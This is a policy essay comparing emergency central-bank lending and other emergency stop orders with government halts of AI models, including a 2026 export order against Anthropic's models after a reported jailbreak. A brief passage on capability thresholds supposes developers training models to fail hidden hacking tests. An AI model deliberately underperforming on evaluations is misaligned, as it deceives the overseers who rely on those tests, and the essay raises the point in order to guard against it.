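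According to Ball, Paulson took charge of the talks in New York although he had no legal authority over the Federal Reserve's loans. Critics had attacked Paulson over earlier rescues, and he ruled out help for Lehman, saying, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." ProMarket mentions an allegation that former Wall Street executives in government disliked Lehman, an old competitor, but Ball's evidence points to political pressure and to officials underestimating the damage Lehman's failure would cause.

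Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, the main reply to Ball, argues that good collateral is not enough if the firm is insolvent. A secured loan to such a firm puts the central bank ahead of the firm's other creditors and makes every later borrower look bankrupt. Lehman had searched the world for investors, but only Barclays wanted it, and British regulators blocked that purchase. The reply cites an estimate by Cline and Gagnon that Lehman owed between $100 billion and $200 billion more than it owned. It adds that a rescue would probably only have postponed the crisis, because the whole financial system was short of capital.

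These estimates are far apart. Lehman reported $28 billion more in assets than in debts, so if its debts actually exceeded its assets by $100 billion, it had overvalued its assets by $128 billion. That is more than twice the $60 billion of assets that Ball considers doubtful. His worst-case calculation still holds if Lehman was insolvent, since the collateral covers the loan as long as the shortfall is smaller than the $115 billion of long-term debt. At the top of Cline and Gagnon's range, the collateral falls $85 billion short.

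Others disagree about what the law required. A critic quoted in Equitable Growth's *Lehman Brothers Once Again…* calls the legal barrier "pure spin", because the statute left the judgment to the Federal Reserve and no court was likely to review it. Wallach, in *Lehman the Lemon, or Lehman the Forsaken?*, answers that "satisfaction" still meant collateral that officials genuinely believed to be sound. On his reading, officials would have had good reason to refuse if they honestly believed Lehman was deeply insolvent. But they would have had to form that belief before deciding, and Ball's strongest evidence is that the records don't show anyone doing the calculations. Ball's claim that the loan would have been safe is less certain.

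There is also an innocent explanation for the difference between Lehman and AIG. By 16 September officials had seen a day of the damage from Lehman's failure, and they may have changed their minds about letting large firms fail. Comparing a written reason from the 14th with one from the 16th would have shown whether they had.

### Who counts as a class

Broad-based eligibility makes it harder to favour particular firms. The Federal Reserve's 2015 rule requires a facility to have at least five eligible borrowers and to supply cash to an identifiable market or sector. Within seven days, officials must publish which market it is meant to help, why the circumstances are exceptional and what the terms are. Outsiders can then ask why a firm that fits the description got nothing.

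The drawback is that a sound firm in trouble on its own cannot get help, even if its failure would hurt many others. Walker argues in *Emergency Tools to Contain a Financial Crisis* that Congress should again allow loans to single firms that are solvent, have good collateral and pay a penalty rate. That would restore a useful power, but it would also bring back the argument over Lehman, which is about whether the firm was solvent and had good collateral.

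Officials can also write a rule that covers a class of firms but is meant for only one. For example, they might open a lending facility to all large insurers when only one needs money. The 2015 rule forbids this if the purpose is to rescue that insurer, but it is hard to prove that this was the purpose.

A central bank can also shut a firm out through the detailed terms of a lending facility. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve widened the collateral that all primary dealers could pledge, "subject to any exclusions or modifications determined by the Chairman". Lehman's New York brokerage was a primary dealer, and it borrowed between $20 billion and $28 billion from the facility after its parent failed. But it could pledge only assets it had held on Friday 12 September, which stopped it from collecting collateral from the rest of the group. The Federal Reserve also refused to lend to Lehman's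 London brokerage, but from 21 September it let the London brokerages of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch borrow. A facility like this would pass the 2015 tests for broad-based eligibility, because those tests cover who may use a facility, not whether all its users get the same terms.

### Why a halt cannot simply cover a whole class

Opening a lending facility to a whole class of banks does little harm to the healthy ones, which can ignore it, but a halt on a whole class of AI models also binds the developers of harmless ones. If Anthropic was right that even one of its smaller models could reproduce the June 2026 exploit, an order against every model able to do so might have taken much of the market offline.

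An order against one model has the opposite problem, because it gives the developer's rivals a chance to win its customers. People may suspect that this was the aim, as some did when Commerce restricted only Anthropic's models. The effect on sales can be hard to isolate. The Decoder's *Anthropic extends free Fable 5 access for subscribers* (2026) attributes the July extension to competition from OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Sol, which Anthropic would have faced even without a halt.

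Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies offer models A and B, and that each model can complete 70 of 100 hacking tasks once testers get past its safeguards. Each has a million customers, and 100 criminals use each for attacks. The overseer has evidence only about A, so it stops only A. If 80 of A's criminals switch to B, 180 of the original 200 can still use an equally capable model, so the halt reduces the number by 10 per cent for as long as it lasts. If 300,000 of A's customers also switch and 100,000 of them never return, A's developer permanently loses a tenth of its customers.

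Stopping A first could still be right if, for example, criminals are already sharing a jailbreak that works on A and nobody knows whether it works on B. But the overseer should not be able to stop A and then do nothing further.

Publishing a capability threshold would give the overseer a common standard before it knew which companies would cross it. The overseer could announce that any model able to complete 60 of the 100 tasks is a candidate for a halt, while keeping the tasks secret so that developers could not train their models to fail them. Both A and B would cross that threshold, so the overseer would need a reason to treat them differently. The overseer could still cheat by moving the threshold to 69.5 after seeing that one model scored 70 and the other 69. To prevent this, any change to the threshold should apply only to later cases, and scores should count as equal when the gap is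 within the test's margin of error.

The threshold would mean little if the overseer never tested B. A law could give the overseer five days after halting A to try the same technique and tasks on comparable models, and require their developers to give testers access. If B resisted the attack, the overseer could keep only A offline and cite the result. If B failed too, the overseer would have to stop B, release A or publish a reason for treating them differently. If a dozen models failed, halting A alone would achieve little, and the overseer would have to choose between releasing it and ordering a much larger shutdown.

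There could be good reasons to treat A and B differently. B might be available only to a few hundred vetted companies, or its developer might have fixed the flaw within a day. B's weights might also be free to download, so an order could not recall the copies, and the overseer should then admit that the danger remains. The decision is harder if hospitals depend on B. Leaving it running might prevent more harm than stopping it, but the same reasoning would protect whichever company had made itself hardest to switch off, much as AIG's size and connections helped it in 2008.

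In June 2026 Commerce might have had a reason of this kind. *Fable 5 vs GPT 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on every major benchmark, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards could in principle have exposed more than a bypass of GPT-5.5's. But general benchmarks do not measure how much a particular jailbreak helps an attacker, and Anthropic claimed that GPT-5.5 could match the capabilities the jailbreak had revealed. A five-day testing duty would have produced an answer by 17 June. On 1 July, after the controls had ended, *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Commerce had never explained them.

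### Alarms from rivals and business partners

A rival developer has the most to gain from reporting a flaw in an AI system. It also has engineers who know how to find one, so an overseer that ignored rivals would lose some of its best warnings. Officials faced a similar difficulty in September 2008, when they urged other financial firms to examine Lehman's books and consider investing. Those firms knew how to value Lehman's assets, but as possible buyers they stood to gain from a low valuation.

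Amazon had conflicting interests in June 2026. As Anthropic's investor and supplier, it could lose money from a halt, but it also develops its own models. It is unclear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a Politico source who said the government had asked for Amazon's feedback. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*, describes Amazon's chief executive as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns, but does not name the others. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that much of the public record came from people with a stake in the story, and that one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

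An overseer cannot settle such a case by guessing at the informant's motives, but it can record the informant's commercial interests in the decision file. It can also have a laboratory with no stake in either company repeat the test, before the order if there is time and within a day or two if not. It should also try the technique on the informant's own models, which would make a rival more hesitant to report a flaw that its own product shares.

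An honest developer might also hesitate to report a real danger. The overseer could reduce that risk by giving developers who report a shared flaw a few days to fix their own models before it considers stopping them. But if A went offline at once while B's developer, which reported the flaw, used those days to make repairs, B's developer would gain the advantage that the rule was meant to remove. A's developer should therefore get the same few days, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

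## Can a firm go to court or claim compensation after an emergency intervention?

A developer that loses customers during an emergency halt will want compensation if the order was illegal or turned out to be a mistake. American law offers less than one might expect. Shareholders of the insurer AIG made the best-known attempt to win compensation after an emergency intervention. In 2015 a judge agreed with them that the government had broken the law when it rescued the company, but he awarded them no money.

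### The shareholders' case against the AIG rescue

On Friday 12 September 2008, AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Over the weekend the figure passed $75 billion. On Tuesday the Federal Reserve approved a loan of up to $85 billion, on condition that the government received 79.9 per cent of the company for $500,000. AIG also had to replace its chief executive and pay 12 per cent interest, while Citibank and Morgan Stanley could borrow from the government at about 3.5 per cent. All but one of AIG's directors thought these terms were better than bankruptcy.

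Starr International, one of AIG's largest shareholders, sued the government in November 2011. Its chairman, Maurice Greenberg, had run AIG until 2005. Nearly 275,000 other shareholders joined the suit, which claimed more than $40 billion. They objected mainly to the government's 79.9 per cent stake. A lender normally returns collateral once the borrower has repaid. AIG repaid its loan, plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees, but the government kept the shares and sold them at a large profit.

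Starr claimed that the stake was an illegal exaction, meaning that officials obtained property by using a power they did not have. Alternatively, it claimed that the stake was a taking, a government seizure or restriction of property for which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires compensation.

Wheeler (2015), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, decided the case after a 37-day trial at which Ben Bernanke, Henry Paulson and Timothy Geithner all testified. He reasoned in four steps:

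- Section 13(3) let the Federal Reserve lend and charge interest. Reserve banks also have "incidental powers", but only to carry out what Congress has authorised, and taking over an insurer is a different activity from lending to one. The demand for shares was therefore unlawful.
- The AIG board's agreement did not cure this. A private party cannot give officials a power that Congress withheld, and AIG had almost no bargaining strength.
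- Only an authorised act can be a taking, so the claim for a taking failed once the claim for an exaction had succeeded.
- Compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. Without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt that week and its shares would have been worth nothing, so the shareholders had lost nothing.

Billions of dollars depended on the last step. Wheeler put the government's profit on the shares at $22.7 billion. Starr's expert valued the stake at $35.4 billion, using AIG's share price on 24 September, but the price was that high only because of the loan. Wheeler followed an earlier case about car dealers who lost their franchises when the government rescued General Motors and Chrysler. The dealers too had to show what their businesses would have been worth if the government had done nothing.

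His comparison of the rescue with no loan at all is open to question. If he had compared it with the same loan on lawful terms, without the shares, he would have found that the shareholders lost most of their company. But nobody knows whether officials would have lent on those terms.

Wheeler himself was uneasy about the result, writing that the government could impose almost any terms on a firm it saved "without fear of reprisal". The government's lawyers had seen the legal risk early. The day after the rescue, one of its outside lawyers wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it". Brookings' *Starr v. United States Ruling Favors Legality over Expediency* called the decision historic but predicted it would have little effect.

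In May 2017 a federal appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was correct. Prost (2017), in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, held that the claim belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. The government had received newly issued shares and had not seized Starr's. If AIG had sold those shares too cheaply, the shareholders' losses followed from AIG's own loss, and AIG would be owed the money.

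Shareholders can sometimes sue directly when a controlling shareholder makes the company sell it new shares too cheaply. But the government owned no AIG shares when it set its terms, and the court did not treat a lender's bargaining power as control. AIG itself could have sued, but its board had refused to. A third judge, Evan Wallach, agreed with the outcome and added that Section 13(3) did not forbid taking shares. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. That left no standing ruling on whether the government could demand the shares, after more than six years of litigation.

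### Why the zero award does not carry over to a halt

The AIG shareholders got no compensation because the government had left them better off than they would have been without it. A halt to an AI system usually leaves the developer worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings in $10 million a day and costs $4 million a day to run. An 18-day halt would cost its developer $108 million in lost profit, and the company's own accounts would show most of that loss.

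The amount of compensation is harder to determine if the danger was real, because without the order, attackers might have used the model, and the developer might have lost customers or faced lawsuits anyway. The loss from a training halt is also harder to value, because an unfinished model has no sales and the loss comes from the delay.

A developer would not have Starr's problem with standing (the right to bring a claim), because the order would be addressed to it, though its investors might. But its managers may prefer not to sue officials who could also stop the company's next model. AIG's board declined to sue, and nobody has reported a lawsuit by Anthropic over the June 2026 export order.

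Proving a loss does not entitle a company to compensation. A developer ordered to halt its AI system could argue that the government acted without hearing its side first, which might get the order lifted. It could also argue that the government took its property without paying, which might get it compensation.

### When the government may act before a hearing

The Constitution generally requires the government to hear people before it deprives them of property, but the Supreme Court has long accepted exceptions for emergencies. In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), federal officials had seized a savings institution in Long Beach, California, and put their own manager in charge, and the owners could have a hearing only afterward. The Court called this drastic but allowed it, reasoning that depositors could not be kept calm during an investigation. It described the power as a "heavy responsibility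 to be exercised with disinterestedness and restraint".

The argument about depositors does not fit an AI developer, whose customers cannot start a run. A closer case is *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), in which city inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they believed had gone bad. The Court let them act without a hearing, since people might eat the meat in the meantime, and the owner could sue afterward and try to show that the poultry was wholesome. But the inspectors had also shut down the rest of the company's business until it handed over the barrels, and the Court thought that was indefensible. By the same reasoning, an overseer worried about one model should not switch off a developer's other models to make the developer cooperate.

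*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) dealt with how soon a hearing must follow a suspension. A grand jury had charged the president of a small Iowa bank with making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which then suspended him without first holding a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court unanimously found this fast enough. It weighed how much the delay would hurt him, what reason the government had for it, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake.

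The grand jury mattered to the last point because it was independent of the FDIC and had already found grounds for the charges. An overseer acting on a single phone call would have no such independent finding, so a court could expect it to offer a hearing sooner. A test by an independent laboratory or a separate judgment by a second official would strengthen the overseer's case for a later hearing. A ninety-day wait would also hurt a developer more than it hurt the banker, since rivals could release better models before the decision came. Some AI bills set shorter deadlines for an appeal.

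### The eviction ban and unlawful orders

Whether a developer could also claim compensation depends partly on a dispute about rent during a federal eviction ban. On 4 September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, barred landlords from evicting many tenants who could not pay, arguing that evicted people would move in with others and spread COVID-19. Congress extended the ban by a month, and the CDC then renewed it several times. In August 2021 the Supreme Court let a lower court's ruling against the ban take effect, because the landlords were "virtually certain" to show that the CDC had exceeded its powers.

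A group of landlords sued for compensation. The government argued, much as Wheeler had reasoned about AIG, that an order beyond the CDC's powers could not be a taking. The trial court agreed, but in August 2024 the appeals court that had decided the AIG case reversed the trial court's ruling by two votes to one.

Prost (2024), in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States*, explained that an act can be unlawful and still be "authorized" under takings law. An act counts as authorized if officials were doing their normal job in good faith and Congress had not clearly forbidden the act. Otherwise, she pointed out, the government could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay because it never had the right to be there.

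Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that only Congress could commit public money, so an agency that exceeded its statutory authority could not create a debt for taxpayers. He put the government's potential liability at more than $50 billion and warned that the risk would deter agencies from acting. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Fed. Circ.'s Eviction Ban Ruling a Big Win for Landlords* also thought the ruling could discourage eviction bans and rent control.

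The full appeals court refused to rehear the case in June 2025, by seven votes to three, and the government let its last deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November. The appeals court had decided only that the landlords' complaint, if its facts are true, describes a taking. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for a landlords' association, overstates the ruling when it says the trial court now only has to work out what each landlord is owed.

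Courts elsewhere have also disagreed about eviction bans. According to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a Los Angeles case that could have settled the matter, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented.

Lawyers doubted that export law covered the June 2026 order. *Darby* would help a developer with that part of its claim, because the Commerce Department could not avoid paying simply by admitting that it had misread the statute in good faith.

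### Is a temporary halt a taking?

The rest of the claim would be harder for a developer than for the landlords in *Darby*, who had to let people stay in their buildings. Courts treat forced occupation as a physical taking, which requires payment even if it is temporary. A halt puts nobody in the developer's data centre, and the developer keeps the model. Prost cites a case in which the government had to pay raisin growers because it made them hand over part of their crop, although limiting how many raisins they could sell would not have been a physical taking. A halt resembles the limit on sales. Officials taking a copy of the model's weights for their own use would be closer to taking the raisins.

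The main precedent on temporary restrictions on the use of property is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A planning agency had frozen nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it drew up new rules. The owners argued that they were automatically owed compensation because they had lost all use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three, saying courts should weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. One reason was that the land would recover its value when the freeze ended.

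An AI model may not recover its value in the same way, because competitors can overtake it within months. The Court said building freezes of more than a year deserve special scepticism, but a year could be most of a model's commercial life. A developer could reasonably ask a court to compare the length of a halt with how long the model would have sold well. Even so, 18 days is a small part of that time, so a claim over the June order would probably have failed.

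The government would also have a defence of public necessity. Courts have long held that it need not pay for property it destroys to stop an immediate disaster. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil depots in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. It paid for the fuel but not for the depots, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal. Halting an AI system is more like a mining case in which federal officials suspended a coal company's permit because its mine would probably have polluted drinking water with acid. The company's claim for compensation failed. Because these cases involved a real enemy and a well-supported risk, they are less helpful for judging a halt of a model that proves harmless.

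Customers would have an even weaker claim than the developer. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output during the First World War, and a buyer with a valuable contract for some of that steel received no compensation. The Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. The California company that sued over losing Fable 5 would have lost for the same reason if it had asked for money.

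### Four rules for compensation

The Constitution would probably not require payment for most short halts, so Congress would have to decide whether a law on halts should provide it. Congress could provide no compensation, pay only for unlawful orders, or also pay for mistaken ones, meaning lawful orders that were reasonable at the time but stopped a model later found to be safe. Another option is to pay firms from a fund that the industry finances.

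Suppose a developer reports a worrying test result and the overseer lawfully halts its model, which costs the company $100 million. The table shows what the developer would lose under each rule, with a fund that repays half. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Developer's loss if the model was safe | Developer's loss if the danger was real |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | $100 million | $100 million |
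| Unlawful orders only | $100 million | $100 million |
| Mistaken orders as well | Nothing | $100 million |
| Industry fund that repays half | $50 million | $50 million |

**No compensation** makes officials most willing to act, perhaps too willing. If a real attack would do $1 billion of damage, a halt is worth its cost when the chance of an attack is above 10 per cent. Officials who pay nothing might order one when the chance is only 2 per cent, to protect themselves from blame. Developers also have a strong reason to keep quiet about what they find.

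**Compensating firms only for unlawful orders** gives officials a reason to stay within the law without punishing them for an honest misjudgment of the danger. Officials might hesitate where their powers are unclear, as Dyk feared, but Congress can reduce that hesitation by writing a clear statute. The rule does almost nothing to encourage firms to report, because a halt that follows an honest report will nearly always be lawful and so go uncompensated. Courts would also need to be able to rule on legality after the halt has ended, or cases could end as Starr's did, without a ruling on that question.

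**Paying for mistaken orders** is fairer to a company that did nothing wrong, but it could make officials too cautious. In the earlier example about audits, only one warning in five was real, but halting every time was still the right policy. Under this rule, the government would owe $100 million for each of the four mistaken halts in every five, an average of $80 million per halt. An overseer that had to pay this from its own budget might wait for proof before ordering a halt. It would also have a motive to insist that every model it stopped had been dangerous. Paying from the Treasury would weaken both effects but not remove them.

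This rule does little to encourage the reports the public most needs. A developer that has found a serious danger still expects to lose the full $100 million if it reports, while one that expects its alarm to be false can report without much fear.

**An industry fund** could compensate a developer whether or not the danger was real, provided the developer reported it promptly. Similarly, the US Department of Agriculture pays farmers for birds it orders destroyed because of bird flu but generally not for birds that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who delays reporting loses money. Because developers would finance the fund through a levy, payments would not come out of the overseer's budget. That might make the overseer careless with the industry's money, so the fund would not replace a second consent or an audit. With few leading developers contributing, one long halt could also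 empty the fund unless the law capped each payment.

There is a case for compensating a company even when its AI model really was dangerous. The developer may be the only one who can see the danger, so if it would receive nothing, nobody may report it. Some people will object to paying such a company, and there is precedent for refusing. A Massachusetts law in force during the Boston fire of 1872 compensated owners whose buildings firefighters pulled down to stop a fire from spreading, but gave nothing to the owner of the building where the fire began. That rule makes sense for fires because neighbours can see them. Repaying half still leaves the developer with a large loss and a reason to test its models carefully.

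The best arrangement is probably for the Treasury to compensate firms fully for unlawful orders and for an industry fund to compensate them partially for lawful ones. A developer that hid what it knew would get nothing from the fund. The government would then pay when officials exceeded their powers, but not when they acted on a reasonable fear that proved wrong.

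## Can rules for emergency lending be applied to an emergency order to stop?

Some controls on emergency lending depend on the firm wanting the money, so they will not work for an emergency halt. Governments' long experience with orders that immediately stop an activity, such as selling a pesticide or flying an aircraft, fills some of the gaps.

### Helping a firm and restricting one

A firm chooses to apply for an emergency loan, whereas an overseer compels an AI developer to stop. When it applies, the firm gives the central bank information about its finances and signs a statement that it is solvent. It can also decline the terms, and if many firms do, officials learn that the terms are too strict, as they did with the Main Street programme in 2020. A developer cannot decline an order to stop, so the overseer has to demand the information it needs and cannot learn from refusals that the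 order is too strict.

A borrower can repay a loan with interest, and the Federal Reserve made a profit on its 2008 lending, but nobody can give a halted developer back the weeks it lost or make its former customers return. Central banks take collateral to limit their losses if they lend to the wrong firm. For an order to stop, an expiry date has to partly replace collateral as a safeguard, because an overseer can limit the harm from halting the wrong model mainly by keeping the halt short.

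Emergency loans and halts also draw complaints from different people. Excluded firms and taxpayers object to loans, often years later, because they need time to find out who got what. After a halt, the developer, its users and the businesses that built services on its model object within hours. The California firm that lost access to Fable 5 sued 11 days after the order. The people a halt protects may never know they were in danger, so they are unlikely to defend it. Anyone reviewing a halt will therefore hear plenty of evidence of the harm it caused and will have to look for evidence of its benefits.

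A central bank can charge reckless borrowers more to discourage the risk-taking that too much emergency lending encourages. A similar penalty wouldn't work for orders to stop an AI system, because too many halts encourage developers to hide problems, and making halts more burdensome would only give them another reason to do so.

### Four orders that stopped something

The table compares four emergency orders. Three came from US agencies and the fourth from the Danish government.

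| Order | Trigger | Speed | Time limit | Review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on short selling financial shares, 2008 | Falling bank shares after Lehman's failure | Immediate | 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if extended | Federal appeals court | Markets worked less well, with no clear gain in prices |
| Suspension of the pesticide DCPA, 2024 | Risk to unborn babies | One day, after years of missing data | 90 days, unless the agency starts to cancel the product | Quick hearing if the maker asks | The maker gave up the product |
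| Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | A second crash in five months | Three days after that crash | None | Courts and congressional inquiries | Flights resumed after 20 months, with repairs |
| Cull of all Danish mink, 2020 | A mutated coronavirus | Announced at once, carried out over weeks | None | Commission of inquiry | The government lacked legal authority, and the industry collapsed |

### The short-selling ban of 2008

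A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. In the week Lehman Brothers failed, officials feared that short sellers were driving down bank shares. A falling share price can frighten a bank's lenders, so the selling might have brought down firms that were still sound. On the evening of Thursday 18 September, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned short selling of financial firms' shares.

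Section 12(k)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act lets the SEC do this without notice or a hearing. One trigger is a threat of sudden and excessive price swings that endanger fair and orderly markets, which the SEC cited almost word for word. An order can last ten business days. The SEC can extend it after finding that the emergency continues, but not past 30 calendar days in total, and the President can end it sooner. An appeals court reviewing the order must judge it on the information the SEC had when it acted, which protects officials from being judged in hindsight.

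The SEC drafted the order hastily. It referred to "securities" in general, and a law firm had to call the SEC to learn that this meant only common stock, according to Baker Donelson's *SEC Issues Short Selling Emergency Order* (2008). Three days after issuing the order, the SEC (2008) amended it to address "technical and operational concerns". On 2 October the SEC (2008) extended the ban, which ended on 8 October, shortly after Congress passed its bank rescue.

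By then the ban covered nearly 1,000 companies. Boehmer, Jones and Zhang (2013), in *Shackling Short Sellers*, found that short selling of the largest companies' shares fell by about 77 per cent, while share prices seemed unaffected. Trading conditions got much worse for all but the smallest quarter of firms, with wider gaps between buying and selling prices and larger price swings during the day.

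Financial shares jumped when the ban began, but the government announced its plan to buy troubled assets from banks on the same day, so the jump alone could not show that the ban had raised prices. Boehmer and colleagues, who pointed out the overlap in a 2010 draft, also looked at companies that joined the list later and found that the ban had not lifted their shares. Someone evaluating an AI halt would need a similar comparison if, for example, rival developers tightened their safeguards in the same week.

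Christopher Cox, who chaired the SEC, said at the end of 2008 that on balance the agency would not impose such a ban again. Boehmer and colleagues posted the first version of their study in June 2009, eight months after the ban ended. The time limit had protected the market long before anyone had good evidence that the ban was harmful.

### Pesticides and the DCPA order of 2024

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally offers a pesticide's maker a hearing before suspending the product. In an emergency it can suspend first but must then meet a heavier burden of justification, according to Crowell & Moring's *EPA’s First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024).

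On 6 August 2024, EPA (2024) announced that it was using this power for the first time in almost 40 years, against DCPA, a weedkiller also known as Dacthal. Farmers used it on crops such as broccoli, cabbages and onions. EPA feared that exposure during pregnancy could change a baby's thyroid hormone levels, a change that scientists have linked to impaired brain development and a lower IQ. Selling, distributing or using DCPA became illegal the next day (AIHA, 2024).

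The order took effect within a day, but EPA had spent years reaching it. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Bans Pesticide Dacthal in Emergency Order Citing Health Risk* reports that AMVAC, the only manufacturer, had failed for years to submit proper data on the health effects. EPA had already suspended a high-concentration version of Dacthal in 2023 and publicly warned farm workers in April 2024.

The power to stop a product overnight is of little use while officials wait for test results that its maker controls. An AI overseer would have the same problem, because developers run most of the tests on their own models. The law could let the overseer halt a model without first proving it is dangerous if the developer fails to hand over required test results. The EPA has a similar power to suspend a pesticide over missing data.

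An emergency suspension lapses after 90 days unless EPA begins the slower process of cancelling the product's registration. This limit would be useful in an AI law because it keeps officials from relying on the emergency power to avoid the ordinary process. In the DCPA case, AMVAC gave up its registrations and EPA cancelled them in October 2024, so no hearing tested the evidence.

Only the manufacturer can demand the quick hearing, although farmers also lose a product they depend on. After EPA suspended another weedkiller, dinoseb, in 1986, growers in the Pacific Northwest had to go to court. Federal judges agreed that EPA had not properly considered what the ban would cost them. A law on AI halts could let hospitals, software firms and other users submit evidence at the first review, so they would not have to sue to be heard.

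### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, after faulty sensor readings led its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator, let the 737 MAX keep flying and reminded pilots how to respond. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

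A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model on 11 March, and European regulators did the same on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding the aircraft, then grounded it on 13 March after satellite data and wreckage pointed to a link between the two crashes. Boeing also recommended the grounding on 13 March.

After the first crash, the FAA already had an estimate that the danger was serious, but it waited for evidence of a common cause. Wanting that evidence was reasonable, since an order would disrupt airlines around the world. Still, this is the clearest of the four cases in which officials did harm by stopping something too late.

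The grounding had no expiry date. A strict 30-day limit, like the SEC's, would have put the aircraft back in the air with the fault unrepaired. Such a limit suits a panic, which usually passes, but a defect remains until someone fixes it. An overseer must therefore be able to renew a halt as long as it can show that the defect is still there.

Boeing could end the grounding largely through its own engineering. It had to change the software and some wiring, and airlines had to give pilots new training. The FAA published the proposed changes for public comment before it lifted the order in November 2020. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion over the affair, but what it had to repair was clear.

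The FAA prohibited flying the aircraft but let Boeing continue building it. Boeing kept its production line running until January 2020, and by then had about 400 finished aircraft that it could not deliver. A developer that kept training a new model during a deployment halt would similarly be betting that the overseer would let it release the model.

Aircraft already in the air could finish their journeys. An overseer could likewise give a hospital an hour to switch to another system if the extra hour added little danger.

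### The Danish mink cull

On 4 November 2020 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced that farmers had to kill all the country's mink, more than 15 million animals. Mink had caught the coronavirus from people and passed it back with mutations. Health officials feared that one variant, found in 12 people, might make the coming vaccines less effective.

Danish law let the authorities order the killing of infected mink herds and those nearby, but not of healthy herds elsewhere. The government admitted this within days, but police had already phoned farmers using a script that presented the order as binding, and many had started killing healthy animals. The food minister resigned that month. In December parliament passed a law authorizing the cull and banning mink farming through 2021. In January the political parties agreed to compensate farmers with an estimated 16 to 19 billion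 kroner, or about $2.5 billion to $3 billion.

In June 2022, a commission of inquiry concluded that the order was unlawful and that Frederiksen's announcement had been grossly misleading. It did not find that she knew at the time that the order had no legal basis. The commission could not read her text messages from the period because her phone had automatically deleted them after 30 days. Parliament reprimanded her. An allied party then forced an early election, which she won.

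This was a tougher review than most central bankers have faced after emergency lending, but it could not undo the cull, and few farmers went back to mink when the ban ended. Two weeks after the announcement, the health ministry said that the feared variant had probably died out, with no known cases since mid-September. Infected farms were still a danger to public health, so the government had good reasons to act against them, but much weaker reasons to kill healthy breeding animals before checking the law.

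The equivalent order for an AI developer would be to delete a model's weights, and emergency powers should not extend to that. An overseer can remove most of the immediate danger by ordering the developer to switch the model off and lock the weights away. Any decision to delete them should wait until after a hearing.

### The Bank of England and market-wide stops for AI trading

The Bank of England has begun to discuss emergency stops for AI in finance. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, warned central bankers in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June 2026 that AI trading agents that react in the same way to the same event could all sell at once and deepen a market fall (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She asked whether markets need guardrails similar to "circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

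Breeden raised this as a research question and did not propose a new power. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which AI agents manage investments. The researchers want to learn which features make the agents behave like a herd.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, argued on 30 September that authorities should begin by understanding and testing the technology and setting up "credible points of intervention", rather than by regulating, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the most important parts of the financial system still made only limited use of autonomous agents. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank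 warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The Bank has some time to do the research. It and the Financial Conduct Authority, another regulator, surveyed 196 British financial firms and found that 80 per cent used AI agents but only 2 per cent gave any of them broad autonomy. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to take high-impact decisions such as executing trades, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

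Circuit breakers already exist for ordinary trading. US exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. Nobody has to decide that there is an emergency, and no trader can complain of being singled out. But investors may rush to sell before a pause begins. China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it after it closed the market twice in four days.

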